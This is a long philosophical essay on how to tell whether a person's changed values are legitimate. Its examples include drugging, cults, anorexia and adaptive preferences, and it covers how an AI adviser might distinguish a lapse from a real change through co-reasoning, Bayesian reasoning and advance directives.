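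Lang asks users to justify the claim that their values have changed, but not the new values themselves. Brad could easily justify that claim, so his adviser would need another test to notice that anything was wrong.

### Endorsing the new value

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished having a desire from wanting that desire to move one to act. An addict who hates his craving hopes to act on a different desire, while an addict who is glad of his craving wants to act on it. Frankfurt was explaining what makes a will free, but his distinction also suggests a simple test of legitimacy, by which a new value is a person's own if she wants it to guide her.

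Brad passes this test because he is delighted to love Schubert, but a contented member of a cult passes it too. Watson objected in 1975 that a higher-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person's own view. Hyun (1999) adds in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that indoctrination and manipulation can also produce higher-order desires.

The test can also reject a value that seems legitimate. Huck's concern for Jim grew out of their friendship, but he thinks it is a weakness and would probably get rid of it if he could. Endorsement is still useful evidence. If someone wishes she could lose a new value, her friends have some reason to help her resist it.

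### How the value came about

John Christman proposed looking at a desire's history in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions. Slightly simplified, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. She did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
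3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Brad's love of Schubert fails the test, because he would have poured the coffee down the sink. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) extends the conditions from desires to values and character traits, but admits that they exclude too much. Someone might love being able to play the piano but hate how his "crotchety old teacher" taught him. If he would have resisted those lessons, his love of playing fails the test, though it surely belongs to him. Christman also concedes that what someone would have done on reflection can depend on irrelevant accidents, such as her mood.

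By 2009 he was asking whether the person would feel alienated from a trait if she reflected on how she came to have it. This test accounts for the pianist, who can resent the lessons without feeling that his playing is foreign to him. It is less clear what the test implies about Brad, who might learn about the coffee, be furious with his flatmate and still go to the concert.

Mele's own account, in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, uses the example of two philosophers. Ann has gradually come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but has other interests, until her dean hires brainwashers who give her a copy of Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses those values wholeheartedly. Nothing about her present values distinguishes her from Ann, so any difference in their autonomy must come from their histories. In outline, Mele holds that a person is compelled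 to have a value if four things are true:

1. She acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life.
2. As a result, she is practically unable to get rid of it.
3. She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
4. She has never had other attitudes that would support it, apart from any that she acquired in the same way and cannot get rid of.

The third condition allows for a smoker who hires a hypnotist to make her care more about her health. The second seems too generous as a test of legitimacy. If Brad could talk himself out of loving Schubert within a week, he would not count as compelled, but his flatmate would still have interfered with his values. Young children are also a difficulty, because a child whose parents teach her from birth to revere a dictator has few capacities for them to bypass. In her case it seems better to ask whether her upbringing prevented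 her from developing those capacities.

Ammann suggests judging a change by how far the person determined it herself and whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. In one example, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully and comes to love jazz. In another, Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz, and the cult uses psychological techniques and drugs to make her love jazz too. Daniel could have stopped at any point, whereas the cult exploited Elsa's psychology to keep her going. On this view legitimacy can be a matter of degree, and someone whose video feed gradually makes them obsessed with jazz falls between Daniel and Elsa.

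But some worthwhile changes are dangerous to stop partway. A woman who adopts a child can't call it off when she notices her priorities shifting, and nobody thinks this makes her love for the child suspect. Ammann acknowledges that such cases are a serious objection, but accepts that the criterion will rule out some changes people would have welcomed, because abandoning it could allow much worse ones. A milder version would depend on the control the adoptive mother had when she chose to adopt, and on whether she can still think critically about her new life.

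### Sour grapes and deliberate change

People can also lose a value without anyone interfering with it. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if it adjusts to what a person can get, without her intending or noticing it, and so spares her frustration. For example, a girl whose parents forbid her to go to university might sincerely say a year later that studying is for people who can't do anything useful.

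Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with deliberate character planning. A woman who learns that she can't have children might decide to spend more time with her nieces, hoping to become closer to them. She is also fitting her wants to her circumstances, but she knows what she is doing and why. Elster thought that planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have, while people with adaptive preferences tend to lower their opinion of what they can't have.

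One way to detect an adaptive preference is to remove the obstacle. If the girl's parents relent and she finds she longs to go, her contempt for studying was probably sour grapes. If she had learned from a year of work that she preferred it to studying, their permission would make little difference. Elster used reversibility in a similar way to distinguish adaptation from learning. The test works less well after twenty years, when she may have built her life around the preference.

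Adaptation isn't always objectionable. A footballer who can no longer play because of bad knees is lucky if he stops minding, and it would be cruel to persuade him to mind again. The girl's case is worse because her parents had no right to stop her, and her new opinion makes her less likely to ever challenge them.

The vegetarian's excuse for eating the stew is close to sour grapes, since she thinks less of a value because it is hard to live by. If the excuse lasts for years and becomes one of her values, its origin counts against it, but not necessarily forever. She could examine it when she isn't hungry, go back to the arguments that once convinced her, and see whether she still disagrees with them. If she does, others have much better reason to respect her view than when she first made the excuse.

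### Gains and losses in understanding

Another approach is to ask whether the move from the old value to the new one makes sense as an improvement. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Charles Taylor argues that people despair of settling moral disagreements because they expect too much. They want criteria that both sides must accept and that are enough to prove one side right. Deep disagreements usually have no such criteria.

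Taylor points out that science has the same problem. Aristotelian physicists and Galileo disagreed partly about what counted as a test of a theory. We can still explain why moving from Aristotle's physics to Galileo's was a gain in understanding, and nobody can explain as plausibly why moving back would be one. Taylor takes this asymmetry from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre and suggests that we can use it to decide between moral positions too.

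An argument about whether a new value is legitimate has to start from something the person already accepts. Taylor distinguishes ordinary wants from goals that a person thinks deserve her commitment. If Taylor stops wanting a strawberry ice cream after lunch, he has lost nothing that mattered. But if someone stopped caring about a goal she thought deserved her commitment, she would think it showed her to be insensitive or morally perverse. She can therefore recognize some changes as losses by her own standards.

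Suppose a father thinks his children ought to fear him. He then realizes that he really wanted them to take his advice, and that frightened children hide things from him. His new view keeps what mattered in the old one and corrects a mistake about how to achieve it. If he went back to frightening them, it would be hard to describe that change as learning something.

The vegetarian could use the same test. Her change looks more like a gain if she can say what she had overlooked when she thought eating meat was wrong than if she can say only that she stopped caring. But people who give up meat and people who go back to it can both say they learned something, and it is not always clear whose account is better. Brad also passes the test, despite the drug. He can explain what he used to miss in Schubert, so his flatmate has arguably given him a gain in understanding by illegitimate means.

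### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used ideas from Taylor and Ruth Chang to map which values people consider wiser than others. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if she no longer needs the second once she has learned to choose by the first. The first value might clarify what was important about the second, or balance it with other things that matter.

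The researchers recruited 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, in another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and in the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

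GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good the slogan was meant to protect, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of what to pay attention to when making such a choice. In the end, 97% of participants had a card, including some who had started with a slogan like "Abortion is murder".

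GPT-4 also wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one of these values to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the start.

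The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages, which passes support from one value to the next. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the support for A also helps D. In 60 conversations about abortion, participants mentioned having had or considered one, and the value they most often expressed was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the method finds relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance.

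Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Those figures are impressive for such divisive questions, but GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Taylor's asymmetry suggests testing this by showing other participants the same moves in reverse. If people judged those stories wise too, the arrows would mainly reflect GPT-4's persuasive writing.

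Even a reliable graph would not show whether a particular person's values had changed legitimately. "Informed Autonomy" would rank just as high if Brad's flatmate had drugged him into adopting it. The graph is better evidence of which values are wise, at least according to Americans, than of how anyone should acquire them.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) later presented the moral graph as an early example of "thick models of value", which represent values with enough structure to distinguish them from slogans. It proposes using these models at several levels of society, including institutions and AI systems.

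### Six cases

The table applies the tests to six ways of acquiring a value, using the 1991 version of Christman's test. Most verdicts depend on details, so the table gives the most typical ones.

| Case | She endorses the value | She would not have resisted the process | Nothing bypassed her capacities | She could have steered or stopped it | She can explain it as a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
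| Education | Usually | Usually, but not if she hated the lessons | Yes, if teachers used reasons and practice | Hardly at first, more as she grows up | Often |
| Falling in love | Usually | Usually | Yes, without a love potion | Partly | Sometimes |
| Religious conversion | Yes | Usually | Depends on what caused it | Varies | Yes, but people who leave can too |
| Joining a cult | Yes | No, or only because she could not reflect | No | No | Yes, but people who leave can too |
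| A button that makes everyone peaceful | Yes, afterwards | Many people would have resisted | No | No | Probably |
| Anorexia | Often | Unclear | Unclear | Less and less | Sometimes, though people who recover may disagree |

Ammann says the criterion of self-determination still needs to be tested on education. A six-year-old doesn't choose her school or what it teaches her. But a good school gradually makes her better at questioning what she learned there, and by eighteen she can reject much of it. It seems reasonable to judge an education partly by whether it develops this ability.

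Nobody chooses to fall in love, so if legitimacy required choice, very little love would be legitimate. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Titania falls for a weaver with a donkey's head because Oberon put magic juice on her eyes. She would have fallen for a bear just as readily. In ordinary love, a person responds to what someone is like, and can be disappointed if she was wrong about them.

Conversion is harder to judge. Saul sets out for Damascus to arrest Christians, sees a blinding light, hears the voice of Jesus, and becomes an apostle. If the voice was real, he learned something very important, but if he had a seizure, it seems to have bypassed his judgment. People who disagree about Christianity will therefore disagree about how he acquired his new values, even if they accept the same criterion. Both sides can more easily assess what he did next. If he studied, argued with opponents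 and reconsidered his experience, and could have gone back to his old life, his faith has a better claim to respect than if it rested on the experience alone.

A cult can be hard to distinguish from a demanding religious order, because both may separate members from their families and fill the day with ritual. Useful differences include whether recruits know what they are joining, whether they can talk to former members, and what happens to those who leave. Elsa's cult is illegitimate on more basic grounds, because it drugs people.

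The peace button is the clearest case in which a good result doesn't make a change legitimate. Ammann would not press a button that magically turned everyone in the world against war, unless it involved some sophisticated process that made the change legitimate for everyone. By the self-determination criterion, that process would have to give people some control over how their values changed, so it would be more like persuasion than magic. Someone could agree that the magic button was illegitimate and still think that preventing every future war justified pressing it, because legitimacy is one consideration among others. But few people would trust anyone else to decide when to override it for the whole world.

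### Anorexia

In a study published in 2006, Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed young women with anorexia and gave them a standard test of competence to make treatment decisions. In the interviews they found difficulties with thinking and changes in values, and they concluded that anorexia may compromise competence in ways that traditional legal approaches miss.

Evans writes in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values* that patients with anorexia commonly value being thin above almost anything, even at the risk of death, and see starving themselves as an achievement. Patients tend to endorse these values on reflection, and clinicians regularly find these patients competent. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* discusses a study by Elzakkers and colleagues in which clinicians judged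 that 46 of 70 women with anorexia had full mental capacity and 24 had diminished capacity.

Evans compares such a patient with a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Both may be competent adults who refuse life-saving treatment because of values central to how they see themselves. Many people would respect the Witness's refusal but not the patient's. Endorsement can't explain the difference, because both endorse their values.

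The cause of their values may better explain the difference between the patient with anorexia and the Witness. Healthy volunteers who ate far too little in a medical experiment developed psychological and social effects similar to those of anorexia. If starvation produces some of a patient's thinking about food, she may also have acquired some of her values from it without using her judgment. But starvation doesn't explain why she began to diet, and the Witness may have grown up in a faith he did not choose. The way they acquired their values supports a distinction between them, but a less sharp one than many people would like.

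Medical Xpress (2011) reports on a study in which patients with anorexia described the illness as separate from their authentic self, and some said that other people's support could help that self gain strength. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* reports a survey in which 72% of respondents agreed that treatment refusal is due to the anorexia and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes or personality.

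Judgments about a patient's capacity can be circular. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes the objection that clinicians sometimes presume a patient incapable just because she has anorexia. *The ability to value* argues that clinicians should not infer incapacity from the content of a patient's values either, because it isn't their place to decide which values are correct. It proposes assessing her ability to value instead, and notes that many patients have conflicting values, such as wanting both to be thin and to stay alive.

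Conflicts among a patient's aims are better evidence of whether her new value is legitimate than her diagnosis is. If a patient with anorexia also wants to finish her degree and see her sister's wedding, a doctor can ask how refusing food fits with those aims without telling her what to care about. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, a recent review, reports that patients are often clear that they don't want to die but may not believe that their death could be near. A patient who refuses food because she doesn't believe she could die soon may be mistaken about the facts, in which case she has not chosen thinness over life.

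One could also wait and ask her what she values when she is no longer starving. But that usually means treating her first, and the treatment might be what caused her later gratitude.

Even if anorexia produced a patient's values illegitimately, it would not follow that doctors may treat her by force. The researchers in the 2011 study thought an inauthentic wish does not necessarily indicate incapacity and cannot by itself justify overriding a refusal. But they did think it gave doctors a reason to keep offering help rather than simply accept the refusal.

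### Outside causes and manufactured endorsement

Every value has causes outside the person who holds it, and *Autonomy and Personal History* grants that nobody is self-made. One might conclude, by reasoning similar to the paradox of self-creation, that Jane's values are no more her own than Brad's.

This does not follow, because none of the criteria above requires a legitimate value to have no outside causes. Jane's teacher and Brad's flatmate are both outside influences. The teacher played Jane the music, pointed things out and left her free to disagree, so her response depended on what she heard and thought. The drug would have worked equally well on Brad if the music had been terrible. That difference remains however far back we trace their histories. Many influences fall between these two, such as a charismatic teacher whose pupils would love whatever he loved.

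The other objection is that manipulation can produce both a new value and the person's approval of it. In the clipboard experiment by Hall and colleagues, a strip of paper was enough to get many people to defend the opposite of an opinion they had given minutes earlier. Brainwashers have more powerful methods, so a convert's sincere approval may be very weak evidence that the new value is legitimate.

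Hyun responds that authentic values must have a history free of coercion and manipulation. But we then need to know when persuasion becomes manipulation, and the person's own opinion may not help. Mele's fourth condition deals with part of the problem, because under it one implanted attitude can't make another authentic. If the dean's brainwashers also gave Beth a belief that hard work is noble, that belief would not make her devotion to philosophy her own.

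A friend of Elsa's could invite her to stay for a month, away from the cult and its drugs, and introduce her to people who had left it. If Elsa then judged the cult by things she had cared about before she joined, such as honesty and her family, and still wanted to return, her friend would have some reason to respect her choice, though not a conclusive one, because the cult could have changed those values too. If the cult refused to let her go, that would be strong evidence against the cult.

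### Repugnant values

Terrible values will sometimes meet criteria that concern only how a person acquired them. Gerald Dworkin, a philosopher who defended an account of autonomy that was neutral about the content of a person's values, accepted that an autonomous person could be a tyrant or a slave. Lang considers an aspiring eugenicist who sincerely believes that humanity's highest good is to eradicate disability, by forced sterilization if necessary. If he reached this view by reading and thinking freely, his change would be legitimate under most of the criteria.

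It seems better not to require that a new value be good for its acquisition to be legitimate. If we did, anyone who thought a value bad would have to call its acquisition illegitimate, and we could no longer say what was wrong with the peace button. We can instead accept that the eugenicist came by his values legitimately and oppose them because they are wrong. We can refuse to help him sterilize anyone and still respect how he changed his mind, as long as we don't treat him as ill or brainwashed.

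Taylor's criterion is less neutral and may count against the eugenicist. Taylor notes that the Nazis tried to justify murder without ever directly rejecting the ban on killing human beings, by claiming that their victims were not really human, had committed terrible crimes or posed a mortal danger. Such claims are open to argument because they are meant to reconcile the killing with a principle that the speaker still accepts. If the eugenicist relies on similar claims about disabled people, someone could show him that his view rests on mistakes. This might not work on a eugenicist who had his facts right but cared less about other people's freedom.

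Lang also hopes that self-examination will tend to weaken bad values, so that an adviser would improve the eugenicist by questioning him. That may be true of many people, but a clever person can also use the questions to strengthen his arguments. As a safeguard, Lang suggests that designers could exclude values well outside the range of present-day moral debate. This would stop an adviser from helping the eugenicist today, but the same rule in Huck's town would probably have stopped one from helping Huck protect Jim.

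## Diagnosing a disavowed value in conversation

The vegetarian's adviser only needs to work out how to interpret her statement at her host's table that vegetarianism was not her aim. Nobody has drugged her, and the adviser doesn't object to either view she might hold about meat. Lang proposes that the two of them settle the question by exchanging reasons, which he calls co-reasoning. The adviser can compare what she has said and done over several years. She knows how she feels and what has been happening in her life, and the adviser never learns most of this. Lang wants the adviser to have more authority than a flatterer but less than someone who makes her decisions for her.

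### The steps of co-reasoning

With Lang's questions for the overburdened utilitarian adapted to the vegetarian, the conversation might go like this:

1. The adviser asks whether she used to think she should avoid meat. If she says she never did, it looks for signs that it misread her.
2. It asks what she was thinking and feeling when it reminded her of her aim.
3. It asks why the aim no longer seems right, whether the diet ever felt too hard before, and what is different this time.
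4. It compares her answers with its record and shows her whatever doesn't fit, such as a message from March in which she called giving up meat the best decision of her year.
5. It decides how much explanation to ask for. An abrupt, large and poorly motivated change needs more than a small one with an obvious cause.
6. It revises its picture of her, keeps it, or leaves the question open.

A revision can be partial. She may turn out to avoid meat except when a host has cooked it, which would explain both the message from March and the stew.

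Whether the adviser keeps its old picture of her values or leaves the question open, its files stay the same, but it should talk to her differently. If it has good evidence of a lapse, it can say so and offer help. If it can't tell, it should admit that and wait for more evidence. Lang points out that there may be no definite answer to why someone now values something differently, or none that she can find by introspection.

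The adviser can't stop her eating the stew. It can only decline to rewrite her aims until she has given it some reason to. It also owes her the reasons it really relied on. This is hard because language models can give plausible explanations that differ from the process that produced their answers. Lang mentions recent progress in looking inside the models, but a simpler precaution would be to rely on evidence the user can check for herself, such as the message from March, rather than a score of 0.83 for commitment to animal welfare.

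The rule about abrupt changes misses someone who drifts away from a value over two years, because no single change is big enough to attract questions. It may also lead the adviser to question someone heavily just after their mother has died. A recent death is an obvious cause, so the adviser should ask the bereaved person fewer questions, provided it knows about the death. To catch drift, it could compare what a person says now with what they said a year ago as well as last week.

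The method also favours people who are good at explaining themselves. A user whose values have truly changed but who can't say why will keep getting advice based on her old values for longer than an articulate user would. Lang leaves to future work the cases of people with little self-insight or little capacity for long discussions. An adviser could give more weight to what these people do over the following months.

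### Lang's defaults and their exceptions

Co-reasoning needs a starting point, since the adviser can't doubt everything at once. Lang has the adviser assume that the person it advises still holds a value she held last month unless something has changed. It should also treat her testimony as evidence, because it knows so little about her life otherwise. Lang considers whether complete data about her body and brain could one day make her testimony unnecessary, but thinks this depends on disputed claims about the mind.

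The adviser supports her dominant perspective by default because she aspires to live by it, and because it often has a long history and a place in how she sees herself. The exception is a subordinate perspective that is the beginning of a new value. Lang argues that if advisers never allowed for this, people would be stuck with whichever outlook they had first. He doesn't say how to recognize such a beginning. One clue is whether she wants to understand the subordinate perspective better. Huck keeps being drawn back to Jim's company and learns from it, whereas the vegetarian probably doesn't hope to learn anything from the stew.

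An adviser should defer to the user most readily when she can show that it misread her. If it inferred that she was a vegetarian from a year of lentil recipes, and she explains that she was cooking for a flatmate, it should correct the mistake and apologise.

Aspirants are hard to diagnose because they may reject good advice without giving up the aim behind it. Suppose Jane's adviser suggests she spend a month on a single string quartet, and she replies that this has nothing to do with what she wants. She can't yet understand how the month would help her. Lang counts this as a way of wrongly disavowing an aspiration, but it is neither weakness nor an excuse. The adviser should explain what the quartet is for, or suggest an easier one.

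Replying to a critic who worried about the adviser's power over its user, Lang compares the adviser to a thorough journal. If you reread years of entries and found that today's opinion was an outlier, you ought to take that seriously. This is right if she claims that she *never* cared about animals, but much less convincing if she says she *no longer* cares. Someone who changes her mind after ten years will have ten years of contrary entries, which show only that she used to think otherwise.

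### Signs and the cases that defeat them

Lang proposes that a feeling of self-betrayal is a sign of akrasia and a feeling of estrangement is a sign of a real change. Both signs depend on what the user tells the adviser about her feelings, so they are only as reliable as her honesty and self-knowledge, which the adviser was already unsure of.

The accounts of each condition suggest further signs that Lang does not propose. The table marks these as "inferred".

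| Condition | Sign | Source | A case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrasia | She feels dissonance, or that she has betrayed herself | Lang | A man raised to think divorce is wrong feels guilty about his own, though he no longer sees anything wrong with it |
| Akrasia | She can't say why she ate rather than declined | Inferred | Someone whose values drifted can't say why either |
| Akrasia | She stops disavowing the value once the temptation has passed | Inferred | A lapsed vegetarian keeps up her excuse because she is embarrassed |
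| Self-ignorance | What she does contradicts what she says even when nothing tempts her | Inferred | A woman who has stopped caring about animals still cooks lentils out of habit |
| Self-ignorance | Her own record surprises her, and then she recognizes herself in it | Inferred | People in the clipboard experiment defended answers they had never given |
| Real change | She feels estranged from her old judgment | Lang | A mother who hasn't slept for a week feels estranged from everything she cares about |
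| Real change | She applies the new view to other people | Inferred | A pianist who has chosen free evenings still urges her pupils to practise |
| Legitimate change | She could have questioned or stopped the process | Inferred | A woman who adopts a child can't stop halfway, and her love is still legitimate |
| Upholding a held value | She acts on it when doing so is costly and nobody is watching | Inferred | A vegetarian dining alone leaves an expensive steak because she feels sick |
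| Acting on an aspirational value | She admits she can't explain it yet and looks for someone to learn from | Inferred | A man enjoys talking to his guitar teacher and never practises |
| Wrong model | She says "never" rather than "no longer" | Lang | A convert paints her former self as worse than she was |

A sign that sometimes misleads can still be useful, because some of the cases in which it misleads are rare. Signs are stronger evidence together when they fail for different reasons. If she feels guilty, a month of ordering vegetables when she eats alone adds more evidence than a sense of self-betrayal, which is nearly the same sign as guilt.

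### What a calm week can show

An invented example shows how much one piece of evidence can change the adviser's probabilities. The morning after the stew, the adviser gives a probability to each of four explanations of the disavowal. For each explanation, it also estimates how likely she would be to keep disavowing the value. It then waits for a calm week, with no tempting dinners, and asks her again. Self-ignorance here means that she still cares about animals without realizing it. If she never cared about them, the model was wrong, even if the adviser got the idea from her.

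Suppose she still disavows the value. By Bayes' rule, each new probability is the starting probability times the chance of that answer, divided by 0.50, the sum of the four products.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of still disavowing it | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrasia | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Self-ignorance | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 14% |
| Real change | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 48% |
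| Wrong model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 18% |

Akrasia was the most likely explanation before she stood by her disavowal in a calm week, and it is now much less likely than real change. But her answer barely helps to separate real change from self-ignorance, because a woman who doesn't know her own values will usually be just as wrong about them on a quiet Thursday as at dinner. Real change was three times as likely as self-ignorance before the calm week and is about 3.4 times as likely after it. If she had taken the disavowal back, the probability of akrasia would have risen to 80%.

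Asking again would be of limited help to the adviser. If it treated a second calm week as fresh evidence, the figure for akrasia would fall to 6%, but the figure for self-ignorance would stay at 14%. Even the fall to 6% would be too large, because people tend to repeat what they said last time. Strandberg and colleagues found that people who had defended a false answer were still leaning towards it a week later.

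Evidence from her actions would change the probabilities more. Suppose the adviser learns that during the calm week she sent money to an animal sanctuary without being asked. It estimates the chance of this at 0.5 if she was akratic, 0.6 if she is self-ignorant, and 0.1 under each of the other two explanations. The probabilities become 40% for akrasia, 34% for self-ignorance, 19% for real change and 7% for a wrong model, so self-ignorance is now more likely than real change.

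All these results depend on the starting probabilities. An adviser that started with 70% for akrasia and 10% for each of the others would still put akrasia first after the calm week, at 37%, with real change at 21%. Some of the starting numbers could come from her own history, such as how often she has come back to the diet before. The rest would be assumptions about how people usually behave, which the adviser can't get from watching her, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued. The calculation is useful mainly because it forces the adviser to state those assumptions, so she can object to them.

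### How would anyone know the diagnosis was right?

To check whether an adviser's estimate of 48% was justified, researchers would need many cases with known answers. No such collection exists, and it is hard to see how to make one without an agreed standard for the true answer.

The obvious way to judge whether a choice fit a person's values is to ask her later, but it is unclear how much later. *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"* (Nagaraj, 2025) raises this problem for a proposal to use AI to help people make decisions that fit their deeply held values and need no further reflection. Nagaraj imagines a seventy-year-old who realizes that a choice endorsed at the time no longer seems right after years of experience, and asks whether the immediate endorsement or the later reappraisal should count. Neither should always count, because the seventy-year-old knows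 more about how things turned out but may also have come to hold different values.

A worse problem is that the diagnosis may produce the endorsement. If the adviser tells the vegetarian she had a lapse and helps her avoid meat for six months, she will probably be glad. If it tells her that her values have changed and starts suggesting steak restaurants, she may be just as content by then. Either diagnosis would look correct. Researchers could avoid some of this by having the adviser record its diagnosis without revealing it or acting on it, then comparing it with what users say and do months later. But that would mean withholding help from some people who had asked for it, and researchers would still have to decide which later evidence to trust.

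The questions asked in a conversation about someone's values can affect the answers. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice about real people's dilemmas in three rounds and fill in a values questionnaire each time. In the second round, most participants first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. The researchers had told the chatbots to support people's thinking without recommending anything or promoting any values.

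Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire towards values that serve their own interests and away from values concerned with other people. One task later, the difference had almost disappeared. The participants were advising strangers and had not disavowed anything, so the study is only indirect evidence about co-reasoning. Still, it is a good reason not to treat what she says at the end of a long talk with her adviser as final. The adviser could ask again a few days later, before discussing anything else.

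The adviser can act sensibly without certainty because its two possible mistakes, dropping a value she still holds and holding her to one she has lost, differ in how bad they are. After the calm week, the probabilities of real change and of a wrong model add up to 66%, and either would be a reason to drop vegetarianism from her aims. The other 34% is a reason to keep it. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the adviser should drop it. If wrongly dropping it would be twice as bad, the expected losses are 0.34 × 2 = 0.68 for dropping it and 0.66 × 1 = 0.66 for keeping it, so the adviser should narrowly keep it.

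The harm a mistake does depends on what is at stake. An unwanted reminder about lentils is a small nuisance, but holding someone to a religious objection to blood transfusions after she has lost her faith could kill her. The adviser can also take a middle course, such as keeping the aim on file but not mentioning it for a month.

### What researchers have tested

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a system can tell akrasia, self-ignorance and real value change apart. The closest work tests parts of the task.

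In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied whether an AI system could infer people's values from casual conversation. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, averaging about 159 exchanges each. In a two-hour interview, they judged how well the AI could identify what mattered to them, answer questions as they would, and explain its conclusions. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. The system's predictions of their answers to a values questionnaire were moderately accurate for broad groups of values, but it overestimated how much people cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. It might well have missed that a man who insists on the family's New Year dinner values tradition. The study was about people's perceptions, so the participants' being convinced was a result in its own right, but a persuasive account of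 someone's values can still be wrong.

A rubric in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, comes closer to distinguishing kinds of change. It separates users who inappropriately adopt an AI's values from those who learn something or clarify values they already held. It also separates regretting an action from regretting a value, which an adviser would need to do after a lapse. But it counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user has reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully, and feels that the result authentically represents her values, which someone with a sincere and well-developed excuse would also feel.

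Researchers can work around the lack of a ground truth by simulating users whose preferences they set themselves. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests assistants on simulated users with scripted preferences, some of which the user may reveal only if the assistant raises the right subject. Nagaraj ran a similar, very small test with two AI agents choosing between a practical car and a luxury one. One agent had a built-in weakness for luxury that conflicted with what the design treated as its considered preference. It still picked the luxury car after a general reminder about practicality, but it overcame the weakness when it was then asked to reflect on its own values.

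Someone could write scripts in the same way for vegetarians who are akratic, vegetarians who are self-ignorant and vegetarians whose values have changed. An adviser that couldn't tell them apart would not be ready for real users. Passing would be weaker evidence that it was ready, because the scripts would reflect the scriptwriter's theory of what akrasia looks like.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes, as rough ideas, an AI coach that would help people separate what they want from what they think they should want, and a "guardian angel" that would warn them before they did something they might seriously regret. Neither proposal includes a way to tell a real change in values from a lapse.

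### Instructions for a later disavowal

If the adviser can't be sure what a disavowal means, it could ask the user beforehand how to treat one. The vegetarian might write: "If I say at a meal that I've given up on this, remind me once and ask me again the next day. If I still say so a month later, believe me."

Psychiatry has a precedent in self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, in which a person with an episodic illness consents in advance to compulsory treatment during a future crisis, even if she refuses it then. The name comes from the hero of the *Odyssey*, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) argues that such a directive can seem the most rational course for someone with bipolar disorder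 who knows what mania will do to her life.

*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that, unlike ordinary psychiatric advance directives, these documents carry the signatures of both the patient and a member of the treatment team, and the patient can't revoke them in the circumstances they cover. The vegetarian could use the same rule for revocation, which would let her cancel her instruction at any time except when someone was serving stew.

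Many people who might need self-binding directives like the idea. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a 2017 survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought it was a good idea for an advance plan to apply even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, support was 82%, and most supporters said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

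The survey had a response rate of under 6%, so it may have attracted people with strong views about advance planning. Among the minority who rejected the idea, 65 gave reasons, and 26 of them said their thinking when unwell was valid. They were disputing which self, the well or the unwell, should have authority over the other, which is a clinical example of the Anchoring Problem.

Approving of self-binding directives is also easier than using them. The Netherlands has had legal provisions for them since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few people complete one and that clinicians rarely provide compulsory care based on one. An adviser could make the paperwork easier, but it would still have to get people to imagine disagreeing with themselves.

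The precedent has limits. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* points out that a Ulysses contract is usually justified because the person expects a period of impaired decision-making, and being tempted by the smell of stew is not that kind of impairment. Even in psychiatry, people worry about enforcing a directive too early. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that these contracts usually apply when the patient is probably still legally competent, and Gergel and colleagues describe the main concern as making sure that the patient's capacity is definitely impaired before the directive is enforced.

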